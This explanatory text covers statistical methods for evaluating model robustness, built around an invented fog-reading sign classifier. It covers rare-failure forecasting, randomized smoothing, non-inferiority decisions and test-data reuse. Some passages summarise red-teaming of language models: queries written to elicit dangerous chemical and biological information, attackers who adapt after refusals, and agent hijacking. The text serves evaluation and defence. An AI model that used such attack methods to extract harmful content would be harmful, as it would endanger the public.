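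The false passes in another experiment are a reason for caution. Tit and colleagues tested networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, in 225 combinations of network and requirement. With a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, their test passed all 107 combinations that a formal method had proved correct, but also 9 of the 112 that it had rejected. Tit and colleagues attributed these false passes to a critical probability that was still too high. In that case, violating inputs exist, but random sampling would practically never find them. Another possible cause is that each copy moved for only 40 steps, whereas the limit on false passes holds strictly only for an unlimited number. All ten repetitions gave the same verdicts, but the samples could have missed the same region every time.

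The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods includes both approaches and calls them "not sound", meaning that they can approve a model that breaks the requirement. When they do find a violation, however, evaluators have an actual input to show the developers.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Chatbot developers may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of rare failures at that larger scale by extrapolating from the test queries that came closest to causing a failure.

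A single answer either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't. If evaluators put the same query to the model many times, they can estimate the probability that it does, which Jones and colleagues call the query's *elicitation probability*. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. It indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of n queries will be. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against ln n:

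−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b ln n.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. If Q is the probability threshold, −ln Q is 9.21 in the first case and 6.91 in the second, so a tenfold increase in queries lowers −ln Q by a quarter. If this pattern continues, −ln Q is 5.18 for 10,000 queries and 3.89 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.56% and 2.1%. The worst of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behaviour about once in 50 tries.

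Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured how likely the model was to give one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers but doesn't cover every way of giving dangerous instructions. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

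| Forecast quantity | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Probability of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line is clearly the better method, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. In one favourable setting, which used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they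 can lead developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

The method did better when Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Its average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases it correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. It was less useful for deciding which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by its forecasts identified the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often.

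A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test, and Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for it. They extrapolated by at most three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by six powers of ten, which they suggest is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That is optimistic, because 1,000 queries can't show whether the line stays straight that far out.

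Later work has tested the idea only in part. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, split 7,725 harmful queries at random, used 30% to estimate how bad the worst of the rest would be, and found the estimates reliable. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The queries were also made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so nearly every question must have appeared in both groups. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes the framework beyond language models and fine-tunes agents so that a small set of tasks better forecasts their worst case. Its results therefore concern agents trained to be predictable.

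Other methods estimate rare behaviour without extrapolating from a fitted line. The slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describe a method for a single rare word. Evaluators record the model's scores for all possible next words on n prompts, split each set of scores into two parts, and combine every first part with every second part. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, in which the rare word may score highest even if it never did in the original thousand. This helps only if the two parts are close to independent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works through progressively higher thresholds of severity, much as multilevel splitting does. It estimated how often 12 language models would use excessive resources under a reference distribution of prompts.

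Developers can also make the test more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulating deployment to estimate how often a model will misbehave, but describes traditional stress tests as still crucial for rare risks. Using both makes sense because a realistic sample removes the error from testing on the wrong queries but not the limit set by the rule of three.

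### A certificate for one input

A model with a low average failure rate can still fail often on a particular input. For a road-sign classifier, a rate of 0.1% could mean that it misreads every sign once in 1,000 passes, or that it misreads one sign in 1,000 every time. In the second case, people who live near the misread sign would have good reason to ask for a guarantee about that sign.

*Randomized smoothing* gives such a guarantee with a stated probability of error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier runs the original on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is *Gaussian*, meaning that each pixel changes by an independent amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

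Suppose the original classifier answers "30" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies shift with it, but most of the shifted ones could also have come from the original image. The share of "30" answers therefore can't fall abruptly. Cohen and colleagues prove that "30" remains the most frequent answer for every change smaller than

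R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. They also show that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the original classifier.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from repeated runs. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent answer and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower bound for its share. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence, so the risk of a wrong certificate for an image is at most 0.1%, and an evaluator who certifies 1,000 photographs should allow for about one wrong certificate. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. For example, if the carmaker sets σ to 0.5 and gets "30" on 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the lower bound is 98.9% and the certified radius is about 1.1.

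The certified radius is limited even when all n copies get the same answer. The lower bound for p is then 0.001^(1/n), which is the earlier zero-failure formula, now at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, this certifies a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values again on a scale from 0 to 1. As Cohen and colleagues explain, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full range, 100 pixels by about a tenth of it, or 1,000 pixels by about a thirtieth. A sticker that turns 500 pixels of a greyscale image from white to black is a change of √500 ≈ 22, which the certificate does not cover. It also does not cover light haze that shifts every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by a tenth of the range, which is also a change of about 22.

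On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified under any change up to a radius of 0.5, 37% up to 1 and 12% up to 3. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 was 67% accurate without an attack, while the one that did best at radius 3 was 44% accurate. These figures are from 2019, so they don't show the best that smoothing can achieve today, but the formula for the radius still limits what Gaussian noise can certify. Other kinds of noise cover other changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for instance, generalises the method and applies it to attackers who change labels in the training data.

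The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the carmaker would have to install that version in its cars and run the original classifier many times for each sign. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image for an answer based on 100 copies, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Certification took 110 seconds per image, but the carmaker could do that in the laboratory.

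### Why a low probability doesn't stop an attacker

Sampling estimates average over a distribution, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that the distribution almost never produces. For example, suppose a classifier's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, and it errs if the changes to the pixels add up to at least 1,000 units. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out. The sum of the changes has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 units, so 1,000 units is ten standard deviations, and the probability of reaching it is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. An attacker who follows the gradient moves all the pixels in the same direction and can cause the error by changing each one by only a tenth of a unit.

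Tit and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show a similar gap between random and worst-case changes. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, their test passed 85% of the images with the critical probability set at 10⁻³⁵, whereas a formal method could prove only 22% safe. The 22% is a lower bound, so the true share of images safe from a worst-case attacker could be anywhere between 22% and 85%. Webb and colleagues accept that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

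The forecasts for language models have the same limit. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns from refusals soon sends queries that the source would almost never have produced. Likewise, if 3,000 random placements of a sticker all fail, the rule of three bounds the success rate of further random placements, but not that of an adaptive attack.

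Smoothing covers an attacker who searches for failures, but only within the certified radius around an image the evaluators have certified. A vandal's sticker changes the image by more than that radius. The carmaker can therefore use sampling estimates for weather and wear, where nobody chooses the inputs, but it needs separate attack tests for vandalism.

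## Deciding whether the objective is met and what to change

Once evaluators have measured a model's robustness and the uncertainty of the measurement, they decide whether the model meets its objective and, if not, what to change. The invented carmaker's objective allows fog to lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and its evaluators have photographed 1,069 signs in both clear weather and fog. The results below are also invented.

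### Two decision rules

The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods counts a system as robust if its measured drop in performance is below the threshold. If the threshold is 5 points, a classifier whose true drop is exactly 5 points passes about half the time, because chance moves the measured drop up or down. Photographing more signs doesn't change this, because the measured drop is still as likely to fall below 5 points as above it.

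The carmaker's protocol instead requires the upper confidence bound to be below the threshold, which limits such passes to 5%. The table compares the two rules for 1,069 pairs, assuming that the classifier reads 2% of signs correctly in fog but misreads them without it.

| True drop | Passes if the measured drop is below 5 points | Passes if the upper bound is below 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99% | 80% |
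| 4 points | 88% | 32% |
| 5 points | 50% | 5% |
| 6 points | 15% | 0.3% |
| 7 points | 2% | less than 0.1% |

The upper-bound rule protects drivers from a classifier that loses 6 points, but it also rejects most classifiers that lose 4. For a given sample size, evaluators can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Laboratories that test physical products face the same choice. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, calls comparing the measured value directly with the limit *simple acceptance*. A laboratory that wants more protection sets a stricter limit for measured values. The distance between the two limits is called the *guard band*. The carmaker's guard band is 1.645 standard errors.

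The United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gives the same multiple for a 5% risk of false acceptance in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024). UKAS and ILAC also associate simple acceptance with a risk of up to 50%, which is the probability that a product violates its specification when the measured value lies exactly on the limit. The 50% in the table is instead the probability that a classifier passes when its true drop lies exactly on the limit.

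UKAS rejects simple acceptance if the laboratory ignores uncertainty. In its example, the specification allows values between −1 and 1, and the laboratory measures 0.5. The product passes whether the standard uncertainty is 0.1, 2 or 10, although the probability that it conforms is practically 100% in the first case and 8% in the last. The carmaker could have the same problem with 24 pairs. If the classifier identified one fewer sign correctly in fog, the measured drop would be 4.2 points and the classifier would pass, even though the upper bound on the drop is about 11 points.

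According to UKAS, laboratories may use simple acceptance if they also limit the uncertainty. The carmaker could fix the draft's rule by requiring a standard error of at most 0.5 points, which would take about 3,900 pairs if the true drop were 6 points. A classifier with a 6-point drop would then pass about 2% of the time. A classifier with a true drop of exactly 5 points would still pass half the time, so the upper-bound rule is better when the threshold is a firm safety limit.

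### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The evaluators also need to distinguish a classifier that has failed from one that they haven't tested well enough. They can do this by calculating a lower bound as well. Let b be the number of signs the classifier reads correctly only in clear weather (lost in fog), c the number it reads correctly only in fog (gained), and n the number of pairs. Then

d = (b − c)/n,

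SE = √{[(b + c)/n − d²]/n},

and the one-sided 95% bounds are d − 1.645 × SE and d + 1.645 × SE. The classifier passes if the upper bound is below 5 points and fails if the lower bound is above 5 points. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

With 60 signs lost and 28 gained, for example, the drop is 32/1,069 ≈ 3.0 points. The standard error is

√[(88/1,069 − 0.030²)/1,069] ≈ 0.0087,

or 0.87 points, which gives an upper bound of 4.4 points.

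| Lost in fog | Gained in fog | Drop | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28 | 3.0 points | 1.6 | 4.4 | Pass |
| 75 | 30 | 4.2 points | 2.6 | 5.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 25 | 7.0 points | 5.3 | 8.7 | Fail |

Using the ISO/IEC draft's rule would change only the result for the 4.2-point drop, which would pass. The data are consistent with a true drop of 3 points, which meets the objective, but also with one of 5.5 points, which does not.

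The carmaker can't approve the classifier after either a failed or an inconclusive test. The next step differs, though, because after an inconclusive test the classifier may already be good enough, and retraining it may waste money. Inconclusive results are common near the threshold. Under the assumptions of the first table, a classifier with a true drop of 4 points gets an inconclusive result 68% of the time.

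ILAC describes a scheme with four verdicts, in which a result just inside the limit is a "conditional pass" and one just outside it is a "conditional fail". The drop of 4.2 points would be a conditional pass. That wording is risky because a buyer may remember only the word "pass", even though ILAC puts the risk of false acceptance in this zone at up to 50%. One of UKAS's example rules uses "Retest" as the middle verdict, which is harder to misread.

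In close cases the verdict can depend on the formula, which is another reason to fix the analysis in the protocol. For paired data, an alternative to the simple formula is *Tango's score interval*, which always agrees with a standard test for such data, according to *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*. It gives the same verdicts as the simple formula for all three results in the table. But with 62 signs lost and 24 gained, the simple formula puts the upper bound at 4.97 points and Tango's at 5.03. For comparisons between separate groups, *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* lists four methods that performed better than the simplest formula in earlier studies.

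### Non-inferiority testing and the burden of proof

As the earlier test of 100 signs showed, finding no significant drop doesn't establish that a model is robust. An ordinary significance test starts from the *null hypothesis* that fog has no effect. Halsey (2025) stresses in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that such a test can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

Suppose a developer photographs 20 signs with and without fog. The classifier gets three signs wrong only in fog and none wrong only without it, so its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower in fog. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance. An outside laboratory tests 20 other signs and gets the same result, so both can truthfully report that they found no significant drop. If they combine their data, the statistic is 6.0, which is significant.

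*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises large replication projects for a similar mistake. The projects counted a replication as successful if neither it nor the original study found a significant effect, but researchers can nearly always get that result by using small enough samples.

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* recommends *equivalence testing*, which asks whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. The carmaker doesn't mind if the classifier reads signs better in fog, so it needs only a one-sided version, the *non-inferiority test*. Its two hypotheses are

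H₀: the true drop is 5 points or more,

H₁: the true drop is less than 5 points.

The evaluators assume that the classifier isn't robust enough and pass it only if the data contradict that assumption, which means the interval's upper bound must lie below 5 points. A small sample gives a wide interval, so a developer who wants a pass has a reason to collect more data, whereas the "no significant drop" rule would give them a reason to collect less.

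The burden of proof can also be reversed. ILAC gives the example of speeding tickets, where police have to be confident that a driver exceeded the limit, so the guard band lies above the limit and gives the driver the benefit of the doubt. A carmaker would apply the same rule if it rejected a classifier only when the lower bound exceeded 5 points.

Regulators use non-inferiority tests for new drugs when it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes the approval of reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. The FDA required a new drug to preserve at least half of that lower bound, so the trial had to rule out mortality 1.05 points higher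 than with streptokinase, which it did.

The FDA treats these two numbers differently. A drug that could be worse than streptokinase by more than 2.1 points might have no effect, so the trial must rigorously rule that out. The 1.05-point limit is a clinical judgement, and the FDA may be flexible about an upper bound slightly above such a limit. If the carmaker wants similar flexibility, it has to set two thresholds in the protocol and state which one leaves room for discussion when a result slightly misses it.

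Drug regulators also require a higher level of confidence than the carmaker does. The FDA and EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, normally use a two-sided 95% interval, which corresponds to one-sided bounds of 97.5%. Under that convention, the deciding bound would be 4.7 points for the carmaker's clear pass and 5.01 for its clear failure, so both verdicts would stay the same.

A classifier can pass a non-inferiority test even when its drop in performance is statistically significant, as in the earlier example with McNemar's test. The FDA notes that a new drug can likewise be demonstrably worse than the old one and still meet the standard.

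The method's main weakness is that careless work can produce a false pass. In an ordinary drug trial, mistakes in giving the treatments or measuring their effects tend to hide a real benefit, so the drug fails, but in a non-inferiority trial they can hide the difference the trial is meant to detect. Suppose the classifier loses 6 points in real fog, but the evaluators took a fifth of their "fog" photographs after the fog had lifted. The expected drop is then 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, which is below the threshold. Taking more photographs in the same way would only make the false result look more certain.

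The FDA therefore asks whether a trial had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference of a given size if one existed. The carmaker can check this the same way it checks an attack, by testing a model that should fail, such as an old classifier it knows performs poorly in fog.

Researchers have begun to apply non-inferiority tests to machine learning. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses one to check whether a classifier's estimated accuracy on a user's data is lower than on the test data by more than a set margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses one to check that a simpler or cheaper model isn't meaningfully worse than the model it would replace. The results normally apply to particular trained models and not to a training method, because retraining adds variation that a test of two fixed models leaves out (*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning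 experiments*, 2026).

### Finding the step to return to

After an unsatisfactory result, evaluators return to an earlier step of the six-step workflow or ask the developers to change the model. The symptom often indicates which of these is needed.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change | Where to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interval is wide and includes the threshold | Too few items | The sample size | Step 2, planning |
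| The attack's success rate doesn't change with the attacker's effort | A faulty search | The attack | Step 2 if the design is poor, step 3 if the program is faulty |
| The score is good, but the model fails in use | The objective leaves out a condition that matters | The objective | Step 1, goals |
| The model clearly fails a sound test | The model isn't robust enough | The model | Step 2, with new items |

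More items help most when the estimate is well below the threshold. If the true drop is 4.2 points, as in the inconclusive test above, the carmaker would need about 9,500 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. Retraining the classifier could be cheaper. If the carmaker does collect more pairs, it can't simply add them to the old ones and apply the same rule, because each extra test raises the risk of a false pass.

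An attack's success rate can also stop changing because the attack has found every weakness within its limits. Suppose a sticker attack succeeds on 300 signs after trying 20 placements per sign, and still on 300 after trying 200. The evaluators can check whether the attack is faulty by removing the limit on the stickers' size. If it still fails on some signs when the stickers can cover them completely, it is faulty. If it succeeds on every sign, the search may still be weak, so the evaluators should try another method of choosing placements before they accept the result.

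Even a classifier with a good score will fail sometimes in use. If the carmaker's cars pass 1,000 signs a day in fog and the classifier is 92% accurate, it will misread about 80 of them. If it misreads 200, the evaluators need to find out under what conditions. Failures with a wet lens or at a visibility of 30 metres suggest that the objective omits a condition or that the cars are being used outside the domain. If the lens was clean and visibility was between 50 and 200 metres, the objective already covers the conditions, so the test photographs were probably unrepresentative and the evaluators should return to step 2.

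A clear failure justifies changing the model only if the test was sound. The evaluators should check the signs that the classifier recognised without fog but not with it for wrong labels, unfocused pictures and pairs that show different signs. Developers who retrain a classifier to pass a faulty test may make it perform worse on the road.

If the test was sound, the developers can retrain the classifier or add another sensor. For failures that are hard to remove, the ISO/IEC technical report also describes having the system signal a problem when it encounters an input pattern that caused a failure in testing. The car could then hand control to the driver, as it does in fog outside the domain of use.

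### Lowering the perturbation after a near miss

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, recommends a different response to a near miss. In its procedure, which Awadid and Robert describe in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, engineers state a requirement as the largest tolerable deviation at a given intensity of perturbation, apply that perturbation to the test data, and compare the model's behaviour with its normal behaviour.

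- If the difference is at or below the threshold, the model meets the requirement.
- If the difference is slightly above the threshold, the engineers may reduce the intensity until the difference is small enough. Alternatively, they can continue down to almost no perturbation, whatever the threshold.
- If the difference is far above the threshold, they stop and report the result, because further evaluation isn't worthwhile.

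The programme has tried the procedure on industrial tasks such as weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the detailed results are confidential. Awadid and Robert don't define "slightly". The rule also compares the measured difference with the threshold without allowing for chance, a weakness it shares with the rule in the ISO/IEC draft.

Reducing the intensity also changes what the assessment tests. Suppose that in fog a classifier gets 90 signs wrong that it got right in clear conditions, and 31 right that it got wrong, so its accuracy drops by 5.5 points. The evaluators photograph another 1,069 signs, this time only when visibility is between 80 and 200 metres. The counts are now 62 and 30, a drop of 3.0 points with an upper bound of 4.5. The classifier has passed, but in thinner fog than the objective specifies.

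The two results together suggest that thick fog is a serious problem. If 30% of the signs in the first test had visibility between 50 and 80 metres, the drop x in that range follows from

0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × x = 5.5,

which gives x ≈ 11 points. The estimate is rough because both measured drops are uncertain, but it is more than twice the permitted loss, in the conditions where the driver can see least. A carmaker that reported only the second test would hide this.

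The procedure is still useful for finding out how much perturbation a model tolerates. For this, it is better to continue down to almost no perturbation than to stop at the first pass, because testing only until the model passes makes a chance pass more likely and leaves weaker perturbations untested. The evaluators should choose the levels in advance and report the drop and both bounds at each. Testing all the levels can be just as useful after a clear failure, when Awadid and Robert would stop, because it may show that the classifier works well in a narrower domain.

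The carmaker might then decide to use the classifier only when visibility is at least 80 metres. That is a new objective, and the carmaker has to justify it by how the cars will be used, not by the score. The carmaker also needs to run a fresh test of the narrower range and test how well the car recognises thicker fog.

Whatever the carmaker decides, its report should show the original requirement and the narrower range side by side.

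| Visibility | When the evaluators chose the range | Drop | Bounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–200 metres | Before testing | 5.5 points | 3.8 and 7.2 | Inconclusive, original requirement not shown to be met |
| 80–200 metres | After the first result | 3.0 points | 1.5 and 4.5 | Below 5 points in this range only, to be confirmed on new signs |

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, provides a model for the accompanying statement. As ILAC explains, a laboratory has to identify the results to which a verdict applies, the specifications met or not met, and the decision rule. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) similarly advises researchers not to change the main metric after seeing the results or silently drop others that came out badly. The carmaker could write that the classifier "lost 3.0 points with visibility between 80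 and 200 metres, but we have not shown that it meets the original requirement for 50 to 200 metres". It shouldn't shorten this to "robust to fog".

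## Repeating the assessment without misleading results

When evaluators repeat an assessment after an unsatisfactory result, a model that isn't robust enough gets another chance to pass by luck, even if they collect new data every time. If they reuse the old data, the developers may also have adapted the model to those items, so its score no longer shows how it will perform on others.

### Many chances to pass

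Suppose the invented carmaker's classifier loses exactly 5 percentage points in fog, the smallest loss that the carmaker's test is designed to reject. It passes a single test 5% of the time. If the carmaker tests it five times, with new signs each time, the probability of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

The probability is the same if the developers retrain the classifier between tests but never get the loss below 5 points. A false pass is most likely near the limit. A classifier that loses 6 points passes at least one of five tests only about 1.5% of the time. Under the ISO/IEC draft's rule, which has no guard band, a classifier at the limit would pass at least one of five tests 97% of the time.

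The carmaker can restore the 5% limit by dividing it over the five rounds, which allows a 1% risk of a false pass in each. The upper confidence bound then lies 2.326 standard errors above the measured drop instead of 1.645. For the same 80% chance of passing a classifier with a true drop of 3 points, each round needs

n ≥ (2.326 + 0.842)² × 0.0691/0.02² ≈ 1,733.8,

or 1,734 pairs of photographs instead of 1,069.

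This works only if the carmaker fixes the number of rounds beforehand. If it can't, it can allow 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second and half the previous round's share in each later one, because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first round then requires 1,357 pairs, but a sixth round would require about 2,770.

Every test that could have led to approval counts as a round. If the carmaker sends the classifier to three laboratories and shows a buyer only the report from the one that passed it, all three tests count as rounds.

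### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, asks users to compare anonymous answers from two models and turns their votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test several versions there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

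In one test, two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but part of that difference may be real.

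The size of the gain in practice is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. But the bias is certainly upward, because the highest of several uncertain scores is too high on average. Singh and colleagues want the organisers to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three.

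They also tested how much developers gain from training on the Arena's data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with questions similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. The higher score comes from familiarity with the test rather than luck, so a larger sample of similar questions wouldn't correct it.

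### How reused test data flatter a model

Testing many models on the same data is fairly harmless if the developers finish all of them before seeing any result. For k models and n test items, a standard bound that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use implies that with 95% probability every measured accuracy is within

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

of the true one. With 10,000 items, ε is 1.4 points for one model and only 2.3 points for 1,000 models. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with *adaptive* reuse, in which developers see how earlier models did before they design the next.

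Blum and Hardt show how much an adaptive developer can learn from scores alone. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The developer submits 400 lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and answers each item with the majority vote of those lists. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. Without looking at a single item, the developer would score about 57% on this test but only 50% on new items. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that the worst-case bias for such two-class problems grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items.

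Honest developers can cause a similar bias. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a common way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random features and an unrelated random label. The simulated analyst kept only features whose correlation with the label was similar in the training and test data, then selected the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%, since no classifier can predict random labels better than chance. The analyst checked the features against the test data as a safeguard, but doing so made the test data useless for judging the classifier.

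### How much harm reuse has done

In practice, researchers have found less harm than these examples suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new images for CIFAR-10, a test set that developers had used for years to choose between models. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models with higher original accuracy lost less, which suggests that reuse of the test set was not the cause, since their developers had had the most time to adapt to the old images.

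*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) also repeated the exercise on ImageNet. Accuracy fell again, but the models' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The study attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder. A 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues looked at about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) both report that this study found little evidence of substantial harm from reusing test data. The 2025 paper also looked at automatic tuning of model settings, and found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of runs and some harm in the rest.

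Blum and Hardt suggest a reason for the good news: developers learn little about individual test items if they use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Feldman and colleagues add that the worst-case bias is much smaller when each item has many possible answers. This helps with ImageNet, but not with a filter that sorts messages into only two classes, attacks and harmless text.

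These studies are only weak reassurance for robustness tests, because Kaggle's contestants receive a score, whereas a carmaker's developers often receive the photographs that the classifier misread and are asked to fix those failures. Suppose the classifier misreads 100 of 1,069 signs only in fog and 25 only in clear weather, a drop of 7.0 points and a clear failure. The developers retrain it on the photographs it misread, and it memorises 60 of the 100 but gets no better at reading other signs. On the same photographs, the drop is now 15/1,069 ≈ 1.4 points with an upper bound of 2.6, which is a clear pass even though the cars are no safer.

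Something similar happens with attacks. In the agent-hijacking experiments described earlier, the upgraded model resisted most known attacks but few new ones.

### The reusable holdout

Evaluators can avoid reuse by collecting new data for every round, but this is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative. The developers have full access to the training data, while a program called Thresholdout guards a separate *holdout* set. When developers ask for a model's accuracy, the program does the following:

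1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The developers learn only that the two figures are close.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
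5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise and the sparse answers prevent developers from learning much about individual items. If the holdout set is large enough, all answers are probably within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy, however the developers choose their models. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the budget for models that do much better on the training data than in reality grows far more slowly. Its growth is limited to slightly less than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) tries to overcome this limit with a different method.

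In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from building a classifier that did well only on the two data sets. For 100 questions, a budget of five and answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, the formal guarantee requires about 28 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones with 10,000 items. But an answer that can be 4 points off is little help to a carmaker whose tolerance is 5 points. The method is more useful for warning developers that they are fitting the training data too closely than for reaching a final verdict.

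### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organisers mainly need to know how good the best submission is. The organisers choose a step size, such as 1 point, and compare each new model's test accuracy with the best published score. If the new accuracy is higher by more than the step, they publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise they repeat the old score.

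For example, if the published score is 90% and a new model gets 90.6%, its developers still see 90%. If the next model gets 91.4%, they see 91%. Small random gains stay hidden, so the attack with random answers gets little information it can use to raise its score.

With a suitable step, the error of the published score is at most of the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n items. It therefore grows only very slowly with the number of submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. If the organisers set the step to 2.5 points, the full bound requires about 330,000 items to keep the published score within 5 points of the truth after 100 submissions, again with 95% probability. That is far fewer than Thresholdout needs, but the Ladder guarantees less, because it covers only the best model so far.

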